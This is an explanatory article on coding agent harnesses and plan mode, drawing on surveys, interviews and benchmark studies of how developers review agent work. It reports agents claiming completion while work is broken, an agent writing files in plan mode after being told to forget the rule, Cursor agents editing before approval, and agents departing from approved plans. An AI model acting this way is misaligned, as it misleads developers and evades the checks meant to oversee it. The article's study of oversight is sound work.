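# Plan mode and coding agent harnesses: how their design affects whether developers review and understand generated code

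## What a coding agent harness is and where developers check its work

A coding agent uses a language model to read a codebase, edit files and run commands, repeating these steps until the model marks the task as done. The model only produces text. The software around it, called the harness, gives it tools, sets its permissions and shows its work to the developer. Anthropic's Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex, Cursor and the agent mode of GitHub Copilot all pair a model with a harness. Because the harness determines when the agent stops and what the developer sees then, its design can affect how much of the generated code anyone reads and how well the code's owners understand it afterwards.

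Use of these tools has grown fast. JetBrains' *AI Coding Agents* (2026) reports that 90% of professional developers used them at work weekly and 68% daily, based on a survey of more than 15,000 in May–July 2026. JetBrains sells coding agents, though it weights its sample to represent developers worldwide. Stack Overflow's *Agents on a leash* (2026) reports that 59% of 1,100 developers and other professionals used agents at work in April 2026, compared with 31% in the company's 2025 survey. Full-stack developers in the April sample were no more likely to use agents than the other respondents, so the mix of occupations does not explain the gap between the JetBrains and April Stack Overflow surveys, which reached different people some weeks apart.

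### The agent loop

The harness runs a loop. The developer types a request, and the model replies with either a final answer or a tool call, which is a request to open a file, change some lines or run a command. The harness carries out the call and returns the result to the model, which then makes another call or gives its final answer. Anthropic's documentation for programmers who build on Claude Code describes roughly this cycle. Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* groups the steps into three phases (gathering context, taking action and verifying results) and adds that the phases blend together. An agent may run the tests, read an error message, open two more files and edit again before it reports anything.

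According to Anthropic's *Loop engineering*, Claude ends the loop in an ordinary session when it judges the task complete or needs more context. In the example of adding a like button, the agent reads the code, makes the edit, runs the tests and "hands back something it believes works" for a person to check. The agent can be wrong. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (Wu, Wermke and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 203 developers who use coding agents, and 41% said they often saw agents claim completion while parts of the work were missing or broken. This figure and the survey's others call for caution because they are self-reports from a volunteer sample, nearly two-thirds of it in the United States.

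Earlier autocomplete assistants, such as the original GitHub Copilot, suggested one or a few lines at the cursor, and the developer accepted the suggestion with a keystroke or kept typing. Mozannar and colleagues, cited by Wu and colleagues, found that programmers using Copilot spent about a fifth of their time verifying its suggestions. But developers read only a little code at a time, with the surrounding code in mind, and decided whether to accept each suggestion before it entered the file. *WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) describes a shift since then towards delegated implementation, in which an agent inspects the repository and modifies several files with less continuous input from the developer. This process does not require anyone to read a given line, so whether someone does depends on the checks the harness offers and how the developer uses them.

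### Where a developer can check

Suppose a small web application lets people save bookmarks, and deleting a bookmark removes it permanently. A developer asks an agent to let users restore deleted bookmarks. A sensible solution is to keep the record, store the time of deletion with it, hide any record that has a deletion time, and add a restore button. The hard step is hiding the records, because every part of the application that lists bookmarks (the main page, the search, the export file) now has to leave out the deleted ones.

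*Human oversight of agentic systems in practice* (Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu, 2026) identifies at least four forms of oversight: setting up control in advance, planning together with the agent, monitoring in real time, and reviewing the work afterward. The findings come from interviews with 17 experienced developers in July and August 2025. Twelve of the 17 worked at Microsoft, as do the researchers, who acknowledge that their questions about what happens before, during and after a run shaped the categories. The categories are still good enough for ordering the checks by where a person can step in.

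Developers can set up checks before they make a request. Many keep a file of standing instructions in the repository for the agent to read, and some maintain a deny list of actions the agent must never take. For the bookmark application, the file might say that all database queries go through one shared module, and the deny list might rule out any command that touches the live database. One developer whom Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed called such instructions "the most important asset"; another had not explored the configuration much and mostly used the default mode. These checks guard only against failures the developer has already met or can imagine.

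The plan comes next, if the developer wants one. In plan mode the agent studies the code and drafts a proposal, and it should change nothing until the developer approves. For the bookmark request, the plan might list the new database field, the main page and the restore button. A developer who knows the application could notice that the list omits the search and the export. Felder and colleagues distinguish between the request, which states the desired change; the plan, which proposes how the agent intends to make it; and the resulting code, which records what the agent actually changed. A developer who reads the plan is therefore checking what the agent intends to do.

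Once work begins, the harness may interrupt it with a permission prompt, a request that the developer allow one action, such as the command that adds the new field to the database. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 63% of developers required approval or a warning before risky actions, though this doesn't show how closely they look before they approve. Later checks can't replace these prompts, because a command can delete data, and a file read can expose a password, without leaving any trace in the code that the agent hands over.

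Between prompts, the developer can watch the running log of the agent's commands, edits and stated reasons. Evidence conflicts on whether developers do this. Most of the people Dhanorkar and colleagues interviewed never looked at the agent's reasoning unprompted, and those who looked at the logs mostly skimmed them. A year later, 57% of the developers Wu and colleagues surveyed said they watched agent output and intervened when needed. Habits may have changed, or people may describe themselves as more watchful in a questionnaire than in an hour-long interview. Task size could also matter, since the interviewers suspected that participants skipped monitoring because they gave agents small jobs that finished quickly. Survey respondents who intervened said they did so more often because the agent had misunderstood the task (65%) or changed more than they had asked for (51%) than because it was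 about to run a risky command (34%). Only 20% of respondents said they logged or audited what their agents did.

After the agent stops, the developer can only check the finished work, by reading the diff, testing the code or both. This is called post hoc review. A diff is the list of lines that a change adds, removes or alters. In a team, the change usually travels as a pull request, a proposed change that a developer submits for review before merging it into the shared code, so a colleague may read the same diff. Participants in the interview study discussed post hoc review more than any other form of oversight, and 56% of the developers in the survey said they inspected diffs. In the bookmark request, if the agent never touched the search page, that page does not appear in the diff, so a reviewer who reads every line can still miss that deleted bookmarks turn up in search results. Corrections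 also add to the reviewing, because the agent may alter code in several places when a developer asks for a fix, and the participants felt they had to review the whole change again.

The remaining check is a test, a small program that runs the code and compares the result with the expected one. Here, a test might delete a bookmark, restore it and confirm that it is back on the main page. Agents run tests inside the loop and often write them too, so a test may pass because it is based on the same misunderstanding as the code. The developer can also open the application and try the feature by hand. In the survey, 38% of respondents relied on automated tests when they reviewed generated code, and 63% compared the output with the requirements.

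### Safety, correctness and understanding

These checks involve different judgements, though developers may call all of them "checking". Someone who approves the database command has judged that it will do no damage, but may not know whether the restore button works. Someone who reads the diff and tries the button has judged whether the code is correct. If the company decides six months later to erase deleted bookmarks permanently after thirty days, whoever makes that change has to know where the application stores the time of deletion and which queries depend on it. Understanding here means knowing the code well enough to change it, and neither of the earlier judgements guarantees it.

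Developers who carefully review code for correctness do not reliably review an agent's actions for safety. In the survey by Wu and colleagues, 105 developers carefully reviewed most or all generated code, but 61% of them still often approved at least one type of action without close review. The share was 67% among less careful reviewers, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Correctness and understanding are harder to separate, since a reviewer normally needs some grasp of the code to judge it. But half of the respondents agreed that they sometimes approved code they did not fully understand because rewriting it would take too long. In interviews by Dhanorkar and colleagues, one developer had shipped a feature in Go, a language they had not known a month before, and said, "I reviewed every line and they looked legit." Another wanted to make a very small change to agent-written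 code, something like a font size, and spent quite a bit of time working out how the code fitted together. A third insisted on reading and approving every line because colleagues in meetings make decisions about connecting their systems to the code and rely on its owner to know exactly how it works; finding errors had little to do with it.

A harness can therefore improve one kind of check without improving the others. Better permission prompts could prevent the loss of a database even if no one learns how the feature works. Better tests could raise the share of code that is correct but lower the share that anyone understands, because developers would have less need to read it.

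### Bainbridge's ironies of automation

The worry that supervising automation erodes the ability to supervise it long predates coding agents. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) drew mainly on cases from process plants, with some from aircraft flight decks. She argued that designers tend to regard the human operator as unreliable and automate whatever they can. This leaves the operator with an arbitrary collection of tasks that nobody knew how to automate, above all monitoring the system and taking over when it fails.

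Taking over requires skill, which fades without use. Physical control deteriorates, so a formerly experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may now be an inexperienced one. Operators also acquire knowledge of the process through use and feedback on the results, and they retrieve it efficiently only if they use it often. An operator who has to step in suddenly also lacks a feel for what the plant is doing at the moment, which manual operators built up by coming to the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift. Operators are called to step in when something has already gone wrong, so they need more skill than usual. Bainbridge added that the first supervisors of an automated plant rely on what they learned as manual operators, which later generations cannot do.

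In her account, monitoring works no better. Experiments on vigilance had shown that even highly motivated people cannot keep their attention for more than about half an hour on a source where little happens. Making operators keep a written log does not solve this, because people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. A deeper difficulty is that the company installed the automatic system because it does the job better than the operator, and then asked the operator to confirm that it is doing the job properly.

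Wu and colleagues apply the argument to coding agents, and their survey results fit part of it. Although 83% of respondents said that agents reduced their workload, 63% rated at least five of ten supervision activities as very or extremely demanding. The activity that most often earned this rating was understanding and reviewing code that respondents had not written. These results are consistent with the claim that automation removes the easy parts of a job and leaves the hard ones. They are not evidence that anyone's skills have declined, because a survey at a single point in time could not detect a decline.

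The analogy fits code review less well, because a plant operator may have only minutes or seconds, whereas a pull request can wait until tomorrow and a reviewer can read it twice. Permission prompts are closer to the control room, since the developer has to predict, in the middle of a task, what an action will do. The loss of practice applies to programming without much adjustment. On this account, knowledge of a system develops through use and feedback, and a developer who no longer writes code gets less of both. As a remedy, Bainbridge suggested letting operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift or, failing that, giving them practice on a simulator.

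Psychologists call two of these lapses automation bias and habituation. Automation bias is the tendency to accept what an automated system produces instead of checking it. Dhanorkar and colleagues saw signs of it in developers who worked with unfamiliar technology, one of whom said of libraries they had never used, "I usually will have to trust the model." Habituation is the weakening of a person's response to something that recurs, as when a developer reads the twentieth permission prompt of the day less carefully than the first. Fewer prompts should slow habituation but would not reduce automation bias. A more reliable agent might even make automation bias worse, if Bainbridge was right that operators stop monitoring effectively once an automatic system has worked acceptably for a long time.

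## How plan mode works

In plan mode, the agent writes a plan before it edits any files, which gives the developer a chance to correct its approach. Companies that make coding agents defend the mode mostly on the grounds that it saves time. JetBrains' *Plan Mode*, the manual page for its agent Junie, says that adjusting a plan is much faster than reverting code that does not match the developer's intent. Anthropic's *Claude Code plan mode as the default starting point*, a lesson for engineering teams, argues that if an engineer keeps the approach in their head, colleagues cannot question it until the code is written, when changing it takes longer. Google's *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) adds that an agent in a read-only mode can explore without making accidental changes. Cline's *Plan Smarter, Code Faster* puts more emphasis on the agent,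 which it says works better once it has taken in the context. Planning could help the agent in this way even if the developer barely reads the plan, but early correction saves time only if someone reads the plan and finds the mistake.

A test by the cloud company Runpod bears on the briefing argument. Runpod ran 22 tasks on real codebases in Claude Code, with and without plan mode, using Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6. *is plan mode worth it?* reports that plan mode cost more, took longer and did not improve accuracy. When adding a command to the Python tool uv, for example, Claude Code scored 95 for $1.47 without a plan and 97 for $2.99 with one. Newer models have since replaced these two. The test also provides little evidence about early correction, which needs a developer who knows something the agent does not.

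### From request to approval in Claude Code

In *What Actually Is Claude Code's Plan Mode?*, the programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined the implementation in December 2025 and found it simpler than he had expected. When the developer presses Shift+Tab to enter plan mode, the harness adds a fairly short notice to the model's context that the user does not want anything executed yet, that the model must make no edits except to the plan file, and that this rule overrides every other instruction. The harness then sends reminders during the session. A chapter titled *Plan Mode*, which analyses the source code of version 2.1.88 from about the end of March 2026, found that the first, sixth and eleventh reminders contain the full text and those in between contain a much shorter version.

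The same text lays out four phases of work:

1. The model reads the code connected with the request and asks the developer questions.
2. It designs an approach.
3. It reads the most important files, compares the design with the original request and asks about anything still unclear.
4. It writes the final plan to a file, including the paths of the main files it intends to change.

*Claude Code Plan Mode Prompt* reproduces the full prompt from version 2.0.76, which adds a fifth phase for handing the plan over. The prompt also encourages the model to delegate work to helper agents. For the bookmark request, one agent might look for existing deletion code while another studies the tests, and a third might then draft the design. Much of the main model's information about the code could therefore come from other agents' summaries, so it matters that the model reads the important files itself in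 the third phase.

The plan is a Markdown text file, and the harness imposes no further structure on it. Claude Code keeps the file in a separate folder, and Ronacher complained that the developer never sees it there. Anthropic has since addressed part of that complaint. According to its current documentation, developers can press Ctrl+G to open the proposed plan in their own text editor and change it before the agent proceeds. In April 2026, according to Anthropic's *Changelog*, the harness also began naming plan files after the developer's prompt instead of using random words, which makes them easier to recognise.

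To finish planning, the model calls a tool named ExitPlanMode, which signals that the plan file is ready. The call doesn't contain the plan, so the harness reads the file from disk and shows it to the developer with a dialog for choosing how to proceed. Ronacher thought a developer could get similar planning behaviour by pasting a version of the prompt into an ordinary session, but not the dialog, because only the harness can open it. The tool was still in use in November 2026, when Anthropic mentioned it in its release notes.

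The agent can also propose plan mode itself, and in version 2.1.88 the instructions on when to do so depended on who was using it. The *Plan Mode* chapter reports that customers' agents were told to prefer planning for any implementation task that was not simple, while agents used by Anthropic's own staff were told to plan only when the approach was "genuinely unclear". For example, only the customer instructions called for a plan before adding a delete button. The planning workflow also differed. The staff agent scanned a few files, wrote a skeleton plan, asked its first questions and revised the plan as answers came in. In the standard customer workflow, the agent explored first and presented a plan near the end, so customers were more likely to see the design as a finished proposal. Both workflows were still being tested, and Anthropic may have changed them since.

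### How the products enforce the read-only rule

A harness can keep an agent from editing by instructing the model not to edit, by checking each tool call and refusing those that would change something, or by removing the editing tools. An instruction fails if the model ignores it. A permission check works whatever the model does, as long as it covers every way the agent can change a file. Removing tools is simpler, but the agent may need some of them to explore. The command line is especially hard to restrict because an agent can use it both to search the project's history and to delete a file.

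Published accounts disagree about whether Claude Code blocks edits in plan mode or only instructs the model not to make them. In December 2025, Ronacher found that the editing tools stayed available, and he saw no enforcement beyond the instruction. The *Plan Mode* chapter, which covers the version from spring 2026, states that the permission system intercepts writes before a tool runs, but the code it reproduces shows only the change of mode. *Claude Code's plan mode is prompt engineering, not hard enforcement*, by a blogger who writes as eyesofish, cites the same line of source code for the instruction but reports no check behind it. In an undated demonstration, eyesofish told the model in plan mode to forget the rule and add "Hello World!" to a file, and the model did so at once. Another article titled *Plan Mode* calls the rule a hard gate, but it deserves less weight because it also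 places the plan file in the project's folder, which conflicts with the other descriptions.

Anthropic's fixes give firmer evidence. In May 2026 Anthropic fixed a bug in which plan mode failed to block file writes if the developer had a standing rule that allowed those edits. This suggests that plan mode already blocked writes in sessions without such a rule, and such a rule could explain what eyesofish saw. *Claude Code v2.1.212 Major Updates* (Ishikawa, 2026) describes a further fix in July, before which plan mode ran commands that create or delete files without asking anyone. For the next few versions, Claude Code asked the developer about every command outside a read-only list, according to Anthropic's *Choose a permission mode*. Now, by default, a classifier reviews those commands instead wherever auto mode is available.

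Claude Code now blocks edits until approval, except in terminal sessions where the developer has made it possible to bypass permissions. In those sessions, commands are not reviewed either. Ronacher works with all permissions granted, so his 2025 account may still describe his own sessions fairly well. For most other users, Claude Code now combines an instruction with a permission check, and the check on commands depends on the classifier's decision.

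Cursor's history illustrates the weakness of relying on the model to obey plan mode. In *Better access management when agent in different mode*, a thread on the company's forum, Arya_Bhatt reported that the agent could be "convinced" to write files during planning. A reply said that plan mode should now edit only Markdown files. Two other threads, *Plan mode allows editing files still* and *Cursor edited a file while in plan mode*, report file edits before approval, the second in a build from March 2026, and replies acknowledged both problems. In *Composer 2 making changes in Plan mode*, the suggested fix was another written rule telling the model never to edit in plan mode, which reportedly made the problem less frequent. Forum threads cannot show how often such edits happen.

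Other products leave different gaps. xAI's July 2026 documentation for its coding agent, *Plan Mode*, warns that the harness rejects editing tools but a shell command can still write to a file. Continue's *What is Plan mode?* describes a stricter design that removes both the editing tools and the terminal. That design still keeps every tool connected through MCP, a standard for linking agents to outside services such as databases and issue trackers, and some of those tools can make changes. Gemini CLI supports read-only MCP tools during planning.

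| Product | How it enforces the rule | Where it keeps the plan | How the developer can change the plan | What follows approval | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Instruction and permission check; a classifier or the developer reviews commands | Markdown file in Claude's plans folder | In a text editor or by asking for changes | Agent starts work in the permission mode the developer picked | Anthropic, late 2026 |
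| Gemini CLI | Limited set of tools; the agent can write only its own plans | Internal plan files | Through conversation | Switch to a mode that allows edits | Kipruto and colleagues, March 2026 |
| Junie | Read-only operations; mechanism not specified | Markdown file | By asking for changes; the file also opens in an editor | Agent implements the plan, or saves it and stops | JetBrains, June 2026 |
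| Continue | Removes editing tools and terminal, keeps MCP tools | No plan file described | Through conversation | Developer switches to Agent mode | Continue, undated |
| Cline | Not specified | Not specified | Through conversation | Developer switches to Act mode | Cline, undated |
| Cursor | Should edit only Markdown files; users report failures | Markdown file | Not specified | Developer presses Build | Arya_Bhatt's thread and *Plan mode allows editing files still* |
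| xAI's agent | Rejects editing tools, but shell commands can still write | Session plan file | By commenting on lines or requesting changes | Agent starts building | xAI, July 2026 |

The products also differ in how they present a plan. Junie usually divides it into tabs for requirements, technical design, testing and delivery steps, and the design tab covers key decisions and trade-offs. The xAI agent lets the developer comment on a single line or a range of lines, as in a diff review. In Continue and Cline, the developer changes modes when ready, and their descriptions mention no separate dialog for approving a finished plan.

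### Short plans and a single approach

Two instructions in Claude Code's fourth phase largely determine what the developer reads. The model should include only the approach it recommends, "not all alternatives", and should keep the plan "concise enough to scan quickly, but detailed enough to execute effectively". These rules save the developer work. Someone approving a dozen plans a day does not want three designs for each, and can quickly compare a list of files with what they know of the application.

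The prompt also keeps alternatives out of the plan, and a reader might need them to disagree with it. The agent proposes to store the time of deletion with each bookmark, so every page that lists bookmarks has to leave out the deleted ones. It could instead move deleted bookmarks to a separate table. The main page, the search and the export would never read that table, so none of them would need to change, although restoring a bookmark would mean moving it back with everything attached to it. A developer who sees only the first design can check whether it is complete but may never learn that the hardest part of the job, leaving deleted bookmarks out of every page, was avoidable. As a partial remedy, Anthropic's lesson for engineering teams advises engineers to ask what the change could break, which step carries the most risk and which other options Claude decided against, but they have to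 think of asking.

Anthropic has tested even shorter plans. The *Plan Mode* chapter describes an experiment in the source code with a control and three progressively stricter versions of the instructions. The strictest set a limit of 40 lines and told the model to delete prose before deleting any file paths. AI Productivity reports that this version also forbade context and background sections. A comment in the code gives figures for unshortened plans over the two weeks ending on 2 March 2026. Their median length was 4,906 characters, or roughly 800 words. Developers rejected 20% of plans under 2,000 characters, and the share rose steadily to 50% for plans of 20,000 or more.

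The chapter concludes that longer plans are not better, but these figures can't show that length causes rejection. Harder tasks probably produce longer plans and leave more to disagree about. Rejection is also an ambiguous measure of quality. In Claude Code's dialog, a developer who rejects a plan stays in planning and tells the agent what to change, which is how the check should work when a plan is wrong. If a shorter plan drew fewer rejections, it could be because the plan was clearer or because it left out decisions developers would have objected to. The experiment's main measure, average session cost, would not distinguish between these explanations.

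### What approval sets off

At the end of planning, Claude Code offers the developer three choices: approve the plan and continue in auto mode, approve it and review each edit individually, or keep planning. If auto mode is unavailable, the first choice accepts all later file edits automatically. If the developer started the session with permission bypass enabled, the first choice switches to that setting, with no further prompts. The most permissive choice comes first in the usual list, and the developer judges the plan and decides how closely to supervise the work in a single answer.

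A developer can also approve a plan by accident. Shift+Tab leaves plan mode when no dialog is open, but it approves the plan once the dialog appears. To leave without approving, the developer has to press Esc first.

After the developer approves the plan, the harness sends the model a message that it can start coding, along with the text of the plan for reference. An optional setting lets the developer clear the planning conversation first. The plan must then contain everything the agent learned, including any answers the developer gave, so an omission that seemed harmless could matter more. Nothing in this process restricts the agent's edits to what the plan describes. If the plan was to add a restore button and the agent also changes how the main page sorts bookmarks, approving the plan will not have shown the developer that change.

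In auto mode, a classifier reviews the agent's actions, and Claude Code encourages the model to continue without stopping to ask clarifying questions. The plan may then be the last thing the developer sees before the finished change. Anthropic presents this as a deliberate shift from watching edits to reviewing documents and results after longer stretches of independent work. In its lesson, Anthropic recommends making auto mode the default, as a team's safeguards mature, for routine work that has a tight specification, limited scope for damage and existing test coverage. It also advises teams to commit the approved plan to the repository as plan.md, so that reviewers can later compare the diff with it.

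### Longer chains of documents

Some tools spread planning over several documents, an approach their makers call spec-driven development. Amazon's coding environment Kiro has the agent write requirements, then a technical design and then a list of tasks. GitHub's Spec Kit moves from a specification to a technical plan to tasks. In Anthropic's lesson, intent.md records what the change is for and spec.md records how it should behave. The engineer gives both to Claude before asking for plan.md, which names the files, the order of work and the tests that will prove the result.

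A separate requirements document gives the reader something to check the plan against. Suppose one of its acceptance criteria (conditions that finished work must meet) is that deleted bookmarks appear only on the restore page. A reviewer who doesn't know the application could then ask whether the plan keeps them out of search results. If the agent writes the goal and the steps in a single document, the same misunderstanding could shape both, and comparing them wouldn't reveal it.

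Plan documents give developers more to read and keep up to date. Anthropic asks engineers to update the plan in the same commit whenever the code departs from it, and suggests enforcing this with a script that runs automatically. For a small change, the documents could easily take longer to read than the diff.

### Planning without plan mode

Ronacher plans with his agents but doesn't use plan mode. He first avoided it because he gives his agents every permission at the start, and early versions of plan mode did not inherit those permissions, so the agent kept asking for approval. By the time he examined the mode, he had settled on another method. He has the agent ask him clarifying questions, answers them in a text editor, and goes through several rounds until he is reasonably happy with a Markdown file that he can hand over for implementation.

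He also doubts that planning needs its own interface. A developer can already ask the model in plain language to plan, and in his view a separate mode adds complexity for little gain. In support, he cited the agents pi, which has no plan mode, and Amp, which was removing its own. Most of all, he wants a file that he can see and edit before anything happens, because he feels more in control that way than he did with Claude Code's built-in version. The editor shortcut partly addresses this objection, but it opens a finished proposal, whereas he writes answers while the plan is being developed.

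Ronacher's method of asking for a plan in ordinary conversation doesn't block edits. If an agent with full permissions misreads the request, it can start coding and the harness won't stop it. Ronacher accepts that risk and already watches his agents work. Plan mode's enforced pause is probably worth more to a developer who doesn't watch, or who is still learning what the agent tends to get wrong.

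## Approving a plan instead of reading the code

A plan is much easier to read than the code it produces. The plan for the bookmark request might fill a page of plain English, while the change could touch dozens of files. A developer who reads that page, asks for a correction and approves the result has made real decisions about the work, so approving the plan can feel like reviewing the code. When the diff arrives, the developer already knows roughly what it should contain and may skim it or skip it.

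A developer who approves the plan instead of reading the code saves time and loses little, provided that they read the plan properly, the plan is sound and the agent follows it. If the plan leaves out the search page, or the agent fails to change that page as planned, a developer who relies on the plan will believe that deleted bookmarks are hidden everywhere and will have no particular reason to check.

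### Four shortcuts in reviewing finished work

Dhanorkar and colleagues also found that the developers they interviewed used four shortcuts to review an agent's finished work. One was to treat the plan as a faithful account of what the agent had done. Five interviewees judged the output largely by how good the plan looked, and one of them said, "I don't care what it does in between." Another developer said that watching and criticising every step was "not scalable if I have to move fast", and so had moved the effort to the start: product requirements, then a technical specification, then a full implementation plan, and finally a list of tasks that the model could "blindly follow".

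Some developers took passing tests as proof that the code was correct. One found it easier to look at test results than to go through the code. Another argued that a team could treat the source code as a black box and let the AI regenerate it whenever requirements changed, if people took full responsibility for the test cases and the tests captured everything the product manager or designer wanted.

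Others skimmed the changes. One developer looked over the method signatures (the lines that name each function and its inputs) before pushing any code, and another asked the agent to diagram how data moved through a large pull request. The remaining shortcut was to trust the agent with unfamiliar technology, as the developer who shipped a feature in Go had done. One interviewee gave the same prompt to two different agents and felt more confident if their answers agreed.

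A plan is a weaker basis for judging finished work than test results or a skimmed diff. The agent writes the plan before doing the work, so the plan can't show whether the agent followed it. Test results and the diff at least depend on the code that now exists.

The researchers at first disagreed about the shortcuts. One saw them as risky and another as a way of coping. They settled on calling the shortcuts imperfect but necessary, since agents produce more than anyone can check in full. This reasonably explains why developers use the shortcuts, but interviews alone cannot establish how often they let errors through.

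### How closely developers read plans

Before building Waypoint, a tool for reviewing plans, Felder and colleagues interviewed ten people who work with coding agents, nine at large software companies and one student. Six described skimming plans, limiting the time they spent on them, or approving them with little or no review. Five had accepted plans they did not fully understand. One developer, who read at most a page before accepting a plan, had skipped a section that would have saved them 30 minutes during a deployment. Another had become so used to requests for confirmation that they no longer discussed the plan and just pressed "Enter, Enter, Enter".

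Skimming a plan does less harm if the developer then reads the code. One of the six developers spent less than five minutes on a plan, then inspected the result line by line. The five who accepted plans without fully understanding them often did so because they could reverse the change later or expected to look at the result.

The argument that plans replace reading the code better fits a different interviewee, who delegated most of the coding and barely reviewed the finished code because "I already saw it in the markdown [plan] before". This developer was not among the six who rushed their plans, and used the plan to identify the core classes worth inspecting. Working without plans had once left them with "a huge changeset that I cannot review", so the plan may have led them to read more code than they would have without it. Felder and colleagues do not report whether any of the ten routinely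 skipped both the plan and the code, which would be the most dangerous habit.

Approval rates from products in everyday use cover far more people but are harder to interpret. Atlassian's agent system, HULA, requires an engineer to approve a plan of file changes before it writes any code. Felder and colleagues report that engineers approved 82% of the plans that HULA successfully generated. That rate could mean that most plans were good or that most engineers approved them carelessly. *AppLooper* (2026), a paper on another agent system, notes that engineers can also refine plans in HULA, so the approved plans may include some that engineers had first corrected.

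Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans they see, compared with 3% of permission prompts, and cites this as a sign that they scrutinise plans more. Rejections also rose with plan length in the early 2026 figures described earlier, which is evidence against the idea that developers give up on long plans and approve them unread.

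The gap between 39% and 3% probably exaggerates the difference in attention, because most permission prompts are for routine commands that nobody has a reason to reject. The 39% is also a share of plans, not of developers. If one developer sends a plan back three times before approving it, and another approves three plans at a glance, then three of the seven plans (43%) were rejected, even though the second developer barely read any. The figure shows that plan review often leads to changes, but it doesn't measure how carefully anyone read the 61% of plans that were approved.

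### Plausible plans with hidden flaws

A developer can read every word of a plan and still miss what is wrong with it. The people Felder and colleagues interviewed often checked whether the agent had understood their request but not whether its plan would work, which was especially hard to judge in unfamiliar code. One described a plan that depended on a connection the company's network did not allow. The rule was in another team's wiki, and the agent had not found it. Another interviewee said that some constraints existed only "in someone's head". A reader who does not already know such a rule cannot tell that the plan breaks it.

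Plans can also be correct but too general. One developer interviewed by Dhanorkar and colleagues gave the example of a journey from X to Y with a break at T. An agent might build exactly that route and hard-code the stop at T, when the developer wanted a new setting for how long to stop. The plan never mentioned that setting, so it left the most important design decision to the agent. Developers said they could not always predict how much detail an agent would need, so some wrote the crucial lines of code themselves and put them in the plan.

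*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) directly tested whether people notice flawed plans. The researchers gave 248 crowdworkers six everyday tasks, such as repaying a credit card or booking a flight, in a simulation with an agent based on GPT-3.5-turbo. The agent wrote a step-by-step plan for each task, and three of the six had flaws. Some participants could edit the plans and others could not. Everyone then said whether they trusted the plan to produce a correct outcome.

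Depending on the task and group, 79% to 97% of participants who could not edit trusted the flawed plans, and 81% to 97% trusted the sound ones. Their trust was therefore almost no indication of whether a plan would work.

Editing did not help much, although 104 of the 121 participants who had the option changed at least one plan. Average plan quality fell slightly on a five-point scale, from 3.8 without editing to between 3.6 and 3.7 with it. Participants made the three sound plans worse and improved only one of the flawed ones. That plan put two currency transactions in one step. The agent turned each step into one action, as a tutorial had explained, so it carried out one transaction and dropped the other. The share of participants who got the correct outcome from this plan rose from zero without editing to only 10–13% with it.

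Professional developers should do better than these participants, because they know their own codebases better than a crowdworker knows a simulated bank, and they have more at stake. Newer models also write better plans than GPT-3.5-turbo. But the currency plan read well as English, and only someone who thought about how the agent would execute it could see the flaw. A developer approving a plan for a large codebase faces a harder version of the same problem.

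Even a reader who judges plans well may not be able to predict which ones will succeed. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) had a language model rate agents' plans for simulated household chores and compared the ratings with the results. The correlation never exceeded 0.18, where 1 would be a perfect match, so a highly rated plan was hardly more likely to work than a mediocre one. However, most plans scored near the top of the scale, which left little variation to compare with the results, and the study tested household chores rather than coding.

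### How often agents depart from a plan

Even a sound plan can be an unreliable guide to the code, because the agent may not follow it after the developer approves it. One interviewee told Felder and colleagues that an agent explained the requirements correctly but then left them out of the implementation. A developer told Dhanorkar and colleagues that an agent made an important technical decision in one part of a project, then forgot it hours later and decided differently in another part.

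*From Plan to Action* (Liu, Dehghan and colleagues, 2026) measured such departures in 21,120 runs of SWE-agent, a research harness, with four models. The agents had to fix problems from SWE-bench Verified and SWE-bench Pro, two benchmarks built from real software projects. The standard plan had four phases: find the relevant code, write a test that reproduces the bug, patch the code, and validate the patch with tests.

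The researchers scored each run from 0 to 1 by multiplying three fractions and taking the cube root:

- the share of planned phases that occurred at all
- the share that occurred in the planned order
- the number of planned phases divided by the number of all phases, planned or unplanned, in the plan and the run together

Suppose an agent finds the bug, patches it and stops. It has completed two of the four phases in the right order and done nothing outside the plan, so its score is (0.5 × 0.5 × 1)^(1/3), or about 0.63.

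How closely the agents followed the plan depended heavily on the model. Devstral-small went through nearly all the phases in order but added other work, while DeepSeek-V3 did little outside the plan but often skipped phases. GPT-5 mini tended to skip the reproduction test on easier problems and follow the plan more closely on harder ones. On SWE-bench Pro, whose problems are harder, compliance averaged 13% lower, though this comparison used only 31 problems.

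Liu and colleagues suspect that a plan loses influence as file contents, error messages and earlier reasoning accumulate after it. Consistent with this, all four models fixed more bugs when the harness repeated the plan every five steps. Even with these reminders, average compliance with the plan ranged from 0.42 in DeepSeek-R1's failed runs to 0.92 in Devstral-small's successful ones.

Departing from a plan is not always a mistake. All four models fixed fewer bugs without the standard plan, so it helped overall. But each model also fixed 11 to 34 bugs without the plan that it didn't fix with it, though much of this was chance. In the cases the researchers inspected, the plan had led the model to write a faulty test and then keep changing the code when that test failed. They conclude that strict compliance is neither necessary nor always beneficial. That is probably right for fixing bugs,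 but if an agent departs from the plan for a good reason, a developer who reads only the plan will misunderstand how the code works, even though the code itself may be fine.

The plan in these experiments was a general routine for fixing bugs, written in advance, and no developer had approved it. Oota and colleagues came closer to plan mode by having agents write a plan for each task and then carry it out. Depending on the model, only 12–25% of runs on SWE-bench Verified completed every checkable step in the planned order. The share was 13–26% for plans of four or five steps and 4–16% for plans of six or seven. The measure is strict because one missed step counts as failure, although extra steps do not.

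It can also be hard to say whether an agent followed its plan. Two people who judged 100 runs from the household simulation had only modest agreement, scoring 0.35 on a scale where 0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The automated check agreed with each of them about as well as they agreed with each other. A developer comparing a finished change with a plan may have similar difficulty.

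A harness can control the order of work itself instead of only giving the plan to the model. Oota and colleagues built versions that did this, for example by splitting a task into smaller goals and assigning each to a separate worker. With DeepSeek-V4, the best of these solved 44% of the SWE-bench problems, compared with 36% when the plan was only text for the model to consult. This suggests that some departures from the plan come from the design of the harness and could become less common. The models in both papers are also much weaker than those now used in commercial coding agents.

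### What happened to plans from plan mode

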